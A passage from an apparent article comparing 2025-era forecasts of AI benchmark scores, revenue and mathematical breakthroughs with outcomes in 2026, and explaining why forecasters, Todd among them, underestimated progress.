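| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Tasks of 3 hours completed 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | Reached in April 2026 |
| $90 billion in yearly revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
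| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054 | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers | September 2026 |

Forecasts about the wider economy were more accurate. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and there have been none.

Todd gives two main reasons why his forecasts were too slow. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the new trend and the old one. He also didn't appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can be as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

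On FrontierMath, the second mistake leads to a large forecasting error. Models solved under 2% of the problems when Epoch AI released the benchmark in November 2024, and 40% by the end of 2025. A straight line through those two scores reaches 64% by September 2026, when the actual score was 94%. The index's formula instead treats equal steps in ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the score, as equal progress. Extending the trend on that scale gives about 86%.

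The index gives a rough measure of the first mistake. In August 2025, when Todd joined a forecasting panel, GPT-5 scored 150 on the current version of the scale. The old trend of 6 points a year would have brought the score to 157.5 by the time Fable 5.2 came out, and the new trend of 14 points a year would have brought it to 167.6. Someone who averaged the two projections would have expected 162.6. Fable 5.2 scored 174, so that forecast would have been 11.4 points too low. Of those points, 5 come from not fully trusting a trend that was already visible, and the other 6.4 come from progress beyond even that trend.

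By this estimate, forecasters made both kinds of error about equally. The part that no trend predicted equals less than six months of progress at the recent rate, so it hardly counts as a jump. It could be the start of a second change of slope, which would fit the bend in OpenAI's loss, but one record score with an uncertainty of about three points is too little evidence to establish that.

*AI 2027*, a well-known scenario published in 2025, described AI taking over its own development within about two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace they had described, and later raised this estimate to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

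The mathematics forecast was the furthest off, by 28 years. Researchers made it in December 2024, when they had no series of partial solutions to famous problems to extrapolate from. Todd, who had put the chance of an AI solution by the end of 2027 at 7%, had expected a wider gap between answering hard questions with known answers and finding something new. He could have seen from FrontierMath scores that models were getting better at answering such questions, but no test measured how far they were from finding something new.
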